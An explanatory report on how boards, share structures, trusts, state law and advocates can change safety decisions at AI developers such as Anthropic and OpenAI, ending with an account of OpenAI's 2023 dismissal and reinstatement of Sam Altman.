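# How boards, laws and safety advocates change decisions at AI developers

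## What counts as changing a safety decision

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft train such models inside larger businesses. They all regularly make safety decisions: whether to train a model, test it further, release it, delay it or withhold it, and whether to keep or weaken a promise about any of these. Employees, researchers, campaigners and sometimes investors try to influence those decisions. A safety advocate is anyone, inside or outside the company, who presses a developer to give something up or accept a delay to reduce harm from its models.

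Most such objections probably fail, though nobody outside the companies can count them. The quality of the argument matters, and so does who has the power to act on it. In a company, that power starts with the board of directors.

### What a board does and whom it answers to

A board is a small group with final legal authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest deals and oversees how executives handle serious risks. Directors meet several times a year, and between meetings the executives decide nearly everything, including most model launches. An advocate who wants to delay a launch will normally deal with executives first. The board still matters in those discussions because the executives know it can replace them.

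In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both incorporated, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care (they must inform themselves before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (they must act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own). Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in the outcome. So even an ordinary company's directors can hold back a model if they judge that a disaster would cost more than the delay. The rule also protects directors who decide to launch on the same facts.

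A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law consider more than returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law leaves the weighting of these interests to the board, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains. Anthropic has warned investors that it may use this freedom to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term share value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.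 The PBC form therefore gives legal protection to directors who choose caution, but it gives advocates much less power to require caution. In Delaware, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, and a member of the public harmed by a model cannot.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general enforces that duty. OpenAI's business is a PBC called OpenAI Group. An agreement with regulators in October 2025 left the board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of it, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation owns only about a fourth of the stock, but it controls the company through its right to appoint the directors.

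That holding was still worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation has also promised to spend $25 billion on causes such as health research. A long delay that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink the money available for those causes, so having a nonprofit parent does not remove the financial motive, though it changes who has that motive and what they would do with the money.

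In a founder-controlled company, one person or a small group holds shares with extra votes and can elect directors without the other shareholders' support. One example is SpaceX, which Elon Musk combined with his AI company xAI in 2026, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts his share of the vote at 85%, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that he will be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval. An advocate who persuaded every other SpaceX director could therefore still fail to change a decision.

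Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. A subsidiary's managers may care a great deal about safety and run good tests, but the parent company funds them and can overrule them, so people who object to a decision may have to convince the parent too. But a parent with other income may be able to afford a delay more easily. CNA reported that SpaceX's satellite internet service made $4.42 billion in operating profit in 2025. That profit helps only to a limited extent, because AI took more than half of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year.

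Real companies mix these forms. The table shows where six developers stood in late 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent; shares not publicly traded | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC; shares publicly traded since November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust for the board majority; seven co-founders for most other shareholder votes |
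| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, a subsidiary of the public company Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary public company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary public company | Elon Musk |
| Microsoft | Ordinary public company | No single controlling shareholder |

The arrangements at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are years old, but founders can sell or convert their shares, so it is worth checking the public proxy statement that each company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. OpenAI's row could change sooner. The company filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 but had not settled on a date, according to Hernandez (2026), *OpenAI files for initial public offering*. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) mentions 2027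 as a possibility.

Anthropic's row is the hardest to fill with one name. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors through a special share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and argues that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Both accounts can be true, because a trust can elect most of a board and still be overruled or removed by others.

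### Five levels of response

We can know who holds power and still not know what would count as influencing them. Political scientists faced this problem when they studied protest. A city council that invites protesters to a hearing and then does nothing has responded in some sense, so a researcher who counts hearings will find more influence than one who counts new housing. In 1975, the political scientist Paul Schumaker addressed this by separating five levels at which authorities can respond to a protest group: access, agenda, policy, output and impact.

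In a hypothetical example, an AI developer plans to launch a model on 1 March. In February, one of its researchers decides that the tests for dangerous misuse were not thorough enough and asks for two more weeks of testing.

1. Access means that the people in charge hear the demand. The head of research gives her a meeting.
2. Agenda means that they take it up as a matter to decide. The launch committee opens a review of her request.
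3. Policy means that they adopt a rule or formal decision in line with the demand. The company writes a rule that models of this kind get two extra weeks of misuse testing.
4. Output means that they carry it out. The launch moves to 15 March and the testers use the time.
5. Impact means that the problem behind the demand gets smaller. The testers find a fault, engineers fix it, and the released model is safer.

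A response can stop at any level or skip one. If the new rule applies only from the next model onwards, this one still ships on 1 March, and she has a policy without an output. If an executive grants the delay as a favour and writes nothing down, the delay is an output with no policy behind it, and the next researcher has nothing to cite. The company could also move the launch by two weeks but assign the testers to something else. That would look like an output from outside, but the testing she asked for wouldn't happen.

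Impact is also an awkward measure, because it depends on what was wrong with the model in the first place, which no advocate controls. If the extra tests turn up no fault, the model is no safer than before, but the company did everything she asked and now has better grounds for confidence, so it would be odd to call her objection a failure.

For decisions about training and release, the output level counts. An objection changed the decision if it led the company to train or test a model differently, or to delay or withhold it. The policy level counts for written commitments because the decision is whether to keep or weaken the rule, although whether the rule works becomes clear only when it conflicts with a planned launch date.

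Meetings and reviews fall short of this standard, mostly because they cost a company far less than changing a decision can. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by 5% (an assumption for illustration), delaying it for two weeks would cost roughly $130 million in revenue. A meeting takes an hour, so a company can easily hold many of them with people whose requests it never intends to grant.

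### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose the launch does move to 15 March. The researcher changed the decision only if the model would have shipped on 1 March without her, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. She and her colleagues may believe she caused the delay, but the company may have been short of computing capacity, another team may have already found the same gap in the tests, or the marketing team may have wanted time to respond to something better that a rival had just released.

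A company's own explanation is limited evidence of why it delayed a release. The company has a motive to credit safety for a technical delay, because "we delayed for safety" sounds better than "our servers were not ready". It may also have a motive to hide a safety reason, if admitting to a safety problem would alarm customers or invite lawsuits.

Researchers in other fields often handle this kind of problem by comparing many cases. Here there are only six developers, and they differ in size, ownership and products. If the two PBCs in the table turned out to delay models more often than the others, the legal form might be the cause. But founders who already worried about safety might equally have chosen that form, and would have delayed models under any other.

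Some objections leave no public trace. A researcher may get a polite refusal and go back to work, fix the problem in a single conversation, or talk an executive out of weakening a rule before anyone has proposed the change in writing. The public record therefore overrepresents resignations and open fights, and nobody can use it to work out how often objections succeed.

Research on legislatures offers a partial remedy. The sociologist Paul Burstein selected policy proposals at random, rather than relying on pollsters, interest groups or his own judgment to choose them, and then studied how public opinion and advocacy affected their progress. A random sample includes proposals that made no progress. The equivalent for AI would be a random sample of all the safety objections a developer's staff raised in a year. Developers don't publish a list of these objections as legislatures do with bills,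 but an outsider with access to internal launch reviews could in principle compile one.

*The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pools articles published between 2000 and 2020 in 68 political science and sociology journals and concludes that usually neither public opinion nor advocacy influences policy. Companies differ from governments, and an engineer whom a developer cannot easily replace has a kind of leverage that a voter lacks. Still, it seems sensible to assume that an objection made no difference unless there is good evidence that it did.

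### Which evidence to trust

Evidence is stronger when it would be less likely to exist if the objection had changed nothing. Documents from the time of the decision and sworn testimony best meet this standard. In the invented case, an email of 20 February in which the launch manager moves the date "so that we can run her tests" would be close to decisive. An email of 10 February that moves the date because of a server shortage, before she had objected, would refute her claim. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them. But they often speak years later and have reputations to protect, so a document from the time usually deserves more weight when it conflicts with testimony.

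Independent reports come next. These are written by regulators, outside assessors and academics who have seen at least some of the records. A report's value depends on how much the company disclosed, who paid for the work and whether the company could edit the result.

Company statements and press accounts from unnamed sources rank last as evidence. Companies choose when to make statements and whom to address. OpenAI gave this reason for announcing its confidential filing in June 2026, as quoted by Hernandez: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is roughly what one would expect of a document meant to sell shares to investors.

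Legally required filings deserve more trust than blog posts because false statements in them can bring penalties. They can also reveal what a company did not advertise. An article in The Conversation reported, based on OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, that the nonprofit had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. The filing is strong evidence that the wording changed, but it doesn't show why, or whether any model was released to the public sooner as a result.

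The reliability of a press report depends on what the reporter saw. In September 2026, the Straits Times ran a Reuters story, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, on the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Reuters had read a copy of the filing, and the document contained that figure when Anthropic published it four weeks later. A story in which an unnamed employee explains why an executive delayed a model gives readers nothing comparable to check. Such an account may well be right, and is often the earliest sign that something happened, but it isn't enough on its own to support a claim about cause.

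### The order of checks

To judge whether an objection could succeed at a particular developer, it makes sense to start with the directors, whom nobody else in the company can overrule. The first questions are who appoints and removes them, who they are, and whether any of them would use their power against the chief executive. The next are who can stop a training run or a release, and whether that person's approval is required or a courtesy. After that, it matters how a researcher's concern reaches someone who can act on it, and what happens to the researcher if she persists, alone or with colleagues. The remaining checks are largely outside the company: what the law requires, who verifies the developer's claims, and what outside groups can threaten if the developer ignores them. At every step, a written power counts for more if someone has used it when doing so required a sacrifice.

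## Who appoints and removes the directors

Many of the documents that determine who appoints and removes a developer's directors are public. An advocate who wants a board replaced can read them to find out whom to persuade.

The best first source on who appoints and removes a Delaware company's directors is its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which lists the classes of shares and the votes that go with each. The company files it with the state, and anyone can buy a copy. The bylaws cover vacancies, meetings and committees. Private contracts can shift votes without changing who owns the shares. In a voting agreement, shareholders promise each other to vote a certain way, and with a proxy, one person hands a vote to another. According to Financial Express, the total of about 245 million Anthropic shares it lists for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes shares he votes by proxy.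 Private companies can often keep such contracts confidential, but companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the important ones.

For each seat on the board, it helps to ask four questions:

1. Who can fill it?
2. Who can remove the person in it?
3. What happens while it is empty?
4. Who can change the answers to the other three?

People often overlook who can change the rules for appointing directors, and such a change can undo the rest of the arrangement. If shareholders can vote to abolish an independent trust that appoints directors, the trust keeps its power only as long as they tolerate it.

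### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and its final prospectus shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
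| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

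General matters include the election of every director who is not a Class T director. If the founders stay united, they win those votes even when every other shareholder opposes them. New investors don't dilute the founders' voting power. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, citing the final prospectus, that the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1% however many Class A shares the company issues.

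Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how it uses the share. Any four of the seven can therefore settle an ordinary shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If the founders fail to reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to ordinary investors, who are probably the group least willing to pay for a delay.

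The founders have a lot of money at stake too. The holdings that Financial Express lists add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $190 billion at the opening price of $111.50. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. If they all do, they will keep more than $5 billion each on average. However, someone who expects to give away most of a fortune may well care less about its exact size.

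If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Five of the seven founders would have to go before this process started. With three left, two people could presumably direct the 50.1%, so control could become much more concentrated before Anthropic took the share back.

After that, Class A holders would elect the directors whom the trust does not. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL reported. Investors could therefore replace only about a third of the directors in a normal year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to discourage hostile takeovers, but many large ones have dropped it because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders. The trust would keep its appointment rights, and Zvi Mowshowitz expects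 it to run Anthropic from that point.

### Who wins a 4–3 vote

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article published in La Nación, explains who fills them. The trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to the article.

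Anthropic wrote on the cover of its registration statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Four is the smallest majority of seven, so the two accounts are consistent if the seventh seat is a Class T seat and "generally" allows for the consent rule. Financial Express shortened this to a power to elect and remove a majority, leaving out the condition that would matter most in a close vote.

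Suppose the trust's three directors move to postpone a model's release, and the founders' three directors oppose them. Or suppose the founders' three propose a merger that the trust's three think would endanger the company's purpose.

| Seventh seat | Motion to postpone the release | Motion to approve the merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes with the trust's three | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| Votes with the founders' three | Fails 3–4 | Passes 4–3 |
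| Empty | Fails 3–3 | Fails 3–3 |

With the seat empty, the trust's directors can block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger. But executives don't normally need a board vote to release a model, so if the board deadlocks over a release, the launch goes ahead. A deadlocked board also can't dismiss the chief executive.

The trust can keep a new person out of the seventh seat by declining to nominate anyone, and the committee can do so by refusing its consent. Neither can easily remove the director in that seat, because removal also needs the committee's consent and, under Delaware's default rule, a director stays in office until a successor takes over. A disagreement therefore favors the current director. If that director usually sides with management, the trust could hold a formal majority for years and still lose the votes it cares about.

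Real boards seldom split strictly by who appointed each director. All seven directors owe their duties to the company, and one chosen by the trust may well decide that a launch is safe. Boards also avoid recorded 4–3 votes when they can. The number of directors on each side still affects private negotiations, because an executive who knows the trust's side is one vote short of a majority has less reason to compromise.

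The trust can't overrule the board directly. Under the powers in the prospectus, it can't dismiss the chief executive itself, NDTV Profit noted. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap the same in December 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and said this would remain true after the trust had chosen a majority of the directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with their directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

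### How the trust can change or lose its power

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

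*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, criticized this provision. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also noted that a trust agreement could leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters did not intend that. At the time, outsiders did not have enough detail to settle the point.

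The 2026 filing answers part of this criticism by confirming that the trust holds a voting share, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees can still overrule the trust together. This may partly explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares with no economic rights and votes on only a few matters. Whether employees would protect the trust or help to remove it probably depends on what it had just done. Staff who joined because of the safety mission might defend a trust that held back a dangerous model, but most of them also own stock, which could give them a financial reason to oppose it.

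Readers can check the trust's position in later years by looking in the charter for the vote needed to amend the Class T provisions and who may take part. A lower threshold, or a new class of shares with a vote, would weaken the trust even if the trustees and their official powers stayed the same. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't bound by the mission ends up with the Class T share. In that case, according to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. How much protection that gives depends on whether anyone can enforce the purpose.

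Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Recent additions include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. The arrangement is meant to prevent investors from voting out a trustee who resists them, but it also means that no outsider can vote out trustees who become passive or friendly with management. Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of stockholders with large enough, long-held stakes can go to court to enforce its terms, but the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, cannot.

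### How slowly the trust appointed directors

The trust was supposed to gain its seats in stages. In late 2023 it could choose one of the five directors. It used that power in May 2024 to appoint Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. A year later it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority.

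Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, compared this with Anthropic's promise that the trust would choose a majority of the board by September 2027. The company was more than a year ahead of that deadline. But a commenter in the online discussion *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff* complained that the trust had left a board seat empty for almost a year, though it could have filled it, and had long had only three trustees instead of five.

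Both descriptions are accurate, since the trust beat its final deadline but was slow to use powers it already had. The commenter allowed for an innocent explanation, that the trustees liked the existing board and saw no need to add to it. It also takes time to find someone who understands the subject, has no conflicts of interest and is willing to serve. But Anthropic was making decisions throughout that period, and the directors the trust could have appointed weren't there to object. The delay is weak evidence that the trust lacked legal power and somewhat better evidence that the trustees were in no hurry to use it.

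### OpenAI's parent and its overlapping board

OpenAI's arrangement looks simpler because the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group without sharing seats with founders or waiting for a committee's consent. When the structure took effect on 28 October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company and received a warrant that could increase its stake if the share price rose enough over the following 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. If votes had followed ownership, the other shareholders could easily have outvoted the foundation.

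OpenAI had earlier proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California and a campaign by outside groups. The two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, then agreed not to oppose the new structure in return for commitments, which included these:

- The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them.
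- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and can halt a release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

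The second commitment goes further than the balancing that PBC law requires, because shareholders' returns are supposed to carry no weight on safety questions. Its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as a safety question. A board could treat a release date as a commercial matter and consider safety only when approving the test results, perhaps without noticing that it had avoided the rule.

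The fourth commitment concerns a more basic weakness, which is that the two boards overlap. At the start, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for voting to release a model, a majority of its board would have to agree, and that majority would have to include people who sat on the company's board themselves. They might agree if new facts came to light, but the foundation would add little as a second opinion on a decision they had just made.

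Two separate directors are better than one, and they can ask questions, put objections in the minutes and perhaps persuade colleagues, but they are still a small minority of the foundation's board. The deadline for the second passed in October 2026, so comparing the two current lists of directors is a quick way to check whether the commitment has had any effect. More separation than the agreement requires would be a good sign.

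Ultimate control of OpenAI rests with the foundation's directors, a small group who choose their own successors, as the members of Anthropic's trust do. An attorney general can sue the foundation if it abandons its charitable purpose or breaks its commitments, while Anthropic's trust has no such outside enforcer. But attorneys general are elected, have many other cases and often depend on the company for information, so someone usually has to bring them evidence before they act.

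### Founder control and DeepMind's attempt to leave it

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the total vote at Meta because he holds most of the shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can propose resolutions at the annual meeting, but a resolution fails if he votes against it, even if everyone else supports it. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at annual meetings.

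Elon Musk has even more control at SpaceX, the parent of xAI, than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Anthropic's founders hold a smaller majority than either man, and at least four of them must agree to use it. An advocate at Anthropic can therefore try to win over several people with different views, whereas at Meta or xAI one person's refusal is final. But the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they may not disagree often.

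Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Over the following years, DeepMind's founders negotiated for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one idea was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind the founders hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind.

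DeepMind had famous researchers, a founder who still ran it and years to negotiate, but its parent company owned its shares. By the time the founders asked for a binding structure, they needed the parent's consent, and the parent had little reason to give up control of technology it had paid for and was still funding. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted unusual structures while they were young and investors wanted to get in, when it was much easier to ask for them. If staff at a subsidiary tell an advocate that they have a lot of independence, the advocate should find out whether the parent could end it without their consent.

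### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's duty to balance interests. The duty would be stronger if the people it is meant to protect could also sue. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less.

Going public therefore greatly reduced the stake a shareholder needs to sue at Anthropic. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% of the company would cost $40 billion, but $2 million buys just under 18,000 shares at the opening price, which a small foundation or a few wealthy employees could afford. At OpenAI, which is still private, a 2% stake would cost more than $10 billion. Few safety groups have that much money, and investors who do would rarely want to sue for more caution.

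If a shareholder gets into court, the judge applies a test much like the business judgment rule. Informed directors without a conflict of interest have met the balancing duty if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve their decision. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report on a model's dangers, discuss it for an hour and vote to release. A judge would probably not ask whether they gave the danger enough weight. The shareholder would have a stronger case if they could show that the directors never read the report, or that a director stood to make money from the launch in a way that other shareholders did not. Owning stock in the company is not by itself a conflict.

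Even a director who got the balance wrong would seldom have to pay damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware law does not treat that failure as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, and companies can protect directors from damages for lesser failings. An investor who thinks the directors were too cautious faces the same obstacles.

The PBC form doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as a reason for creating the trust.

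A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI began as one in 2023, under Nevada law, and had dropped the status by May 2024. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it, so outsiders who relied on the old status were using information more than a year out of date. A company's current state filing is therefore worth checking before basing an argument on its legal purpose.

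### Does insulation from investors make a company safer?

The argument for insulation begins with the fact that ordinary directors may have to accept a very high offer for their company. Gadinis used the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could also have weighed the effect on the public. The power to refuse could matter a great deal if a buyer with no interest in safety made a similar offer for an AI developer.

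Anthropic's share classes also make it harder for shareholders to force through an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to the summary of the prospectus in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company presents its founders as especially well suited to look after its mission, and it warns investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from their own. A company that wanted only to please the stock market would be unlikely to choose this structure, so it is some evidence that the founders meant what they said about the mission.

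Critics reply that independence from investors removes a director's financial reason to put profit first but doesn't give the director a reason to put safety first. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made this argument in Harvard Business Review in December 2023. A trustee with no shares can still admire the chief executive, worry about a Chinese competitor or sincerely believe that the fastest route is also the safest. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about the Anthropic filing, Frazier (2026) asked Tallarita what could make safety commitments last when they seriously conflict with profit.

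Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced their work benefits humanity that they don't ask how anyone would measure the benefit. A founder who thinks this way could use the freedom the structure provides to move faster. Another critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, described Anthropic's governance as weak and open to investors' influence, and argued that the need to raise money and keep up with rivals drives the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

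The founders' votes can't remove that last kind of pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It needs revenue from new models to pay its suppliers, even if they have no vote. Anthropic would owe them the same amount if a trust controlled all seven board seats. Insulating the board makes it harder for shareholders to punish caution, but the company can still run short of money if it delays for long enough.

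Insulation can also make outsiders less useful as allies. An ordinary company's board might listen to a large pension fund that worried about a disaster, because the fund could vote against the directors. At Anthropic, such a fund can't outvote the founders. Gadinis does think the public listing helps outsiders in one way, because Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports and will face questions from investors. He thinks the resulting openness could be as powerful as the formal mechanisms. This information would help a regulator or a journalist as much as a shareholder.

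On balance, the structures at Anthropic and OpenAI make a costly safety decision more feasible than it would be at an ordinary company with the same finances. They remove the common excuse that shareholders would never allow it. They don't make such a decision likely or give outside advocates a vote. The better test is whether the people with the power to appoint directors have ever used it against management's wishes, and there is no public example of Anthropic's trust doing so.

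In November 2023, before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned five days later. Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

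## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back

The four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman had the legal power to do so, but by the time they took him back, three of them had agreed to leave the board.

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. Directors and executives testified under oath about Altman's conduct, some of them in depositions, which are recorded interviews by lawyers before a trial. In May 2026, a jury decided in two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Altman had misled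 the board.

### Six directors and four votes

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and appointed the chief executive. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on its members.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outside directors needed either Brockman or Sutskever to vote with them.

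Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had seen no chance of it while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so four votes would not have been a majority.

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

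*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced it the next day in a short public post. The only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit as president.

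Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had known nothing about the dismissal beforehand and could not get clear answers from directors afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Employees and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to bring back Altman and Brockman. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it and the others were more open to it, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday 19 November, the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as Axios reported in *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman* (2023). The directors said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined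 their ability to supervise the company. Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there, according to MarketBeat (2023). One count found 738 signatures, and Field gives a later figure of more than 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so at least 95% signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

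Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman faced an internal investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

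### What the directors said they knew

Toner gave her fullest public account in a podcast six months later. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, Fortune (2024) reported. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

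McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said that Altman resisted oversight and that senior staff brought complaints about him to the board. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider.

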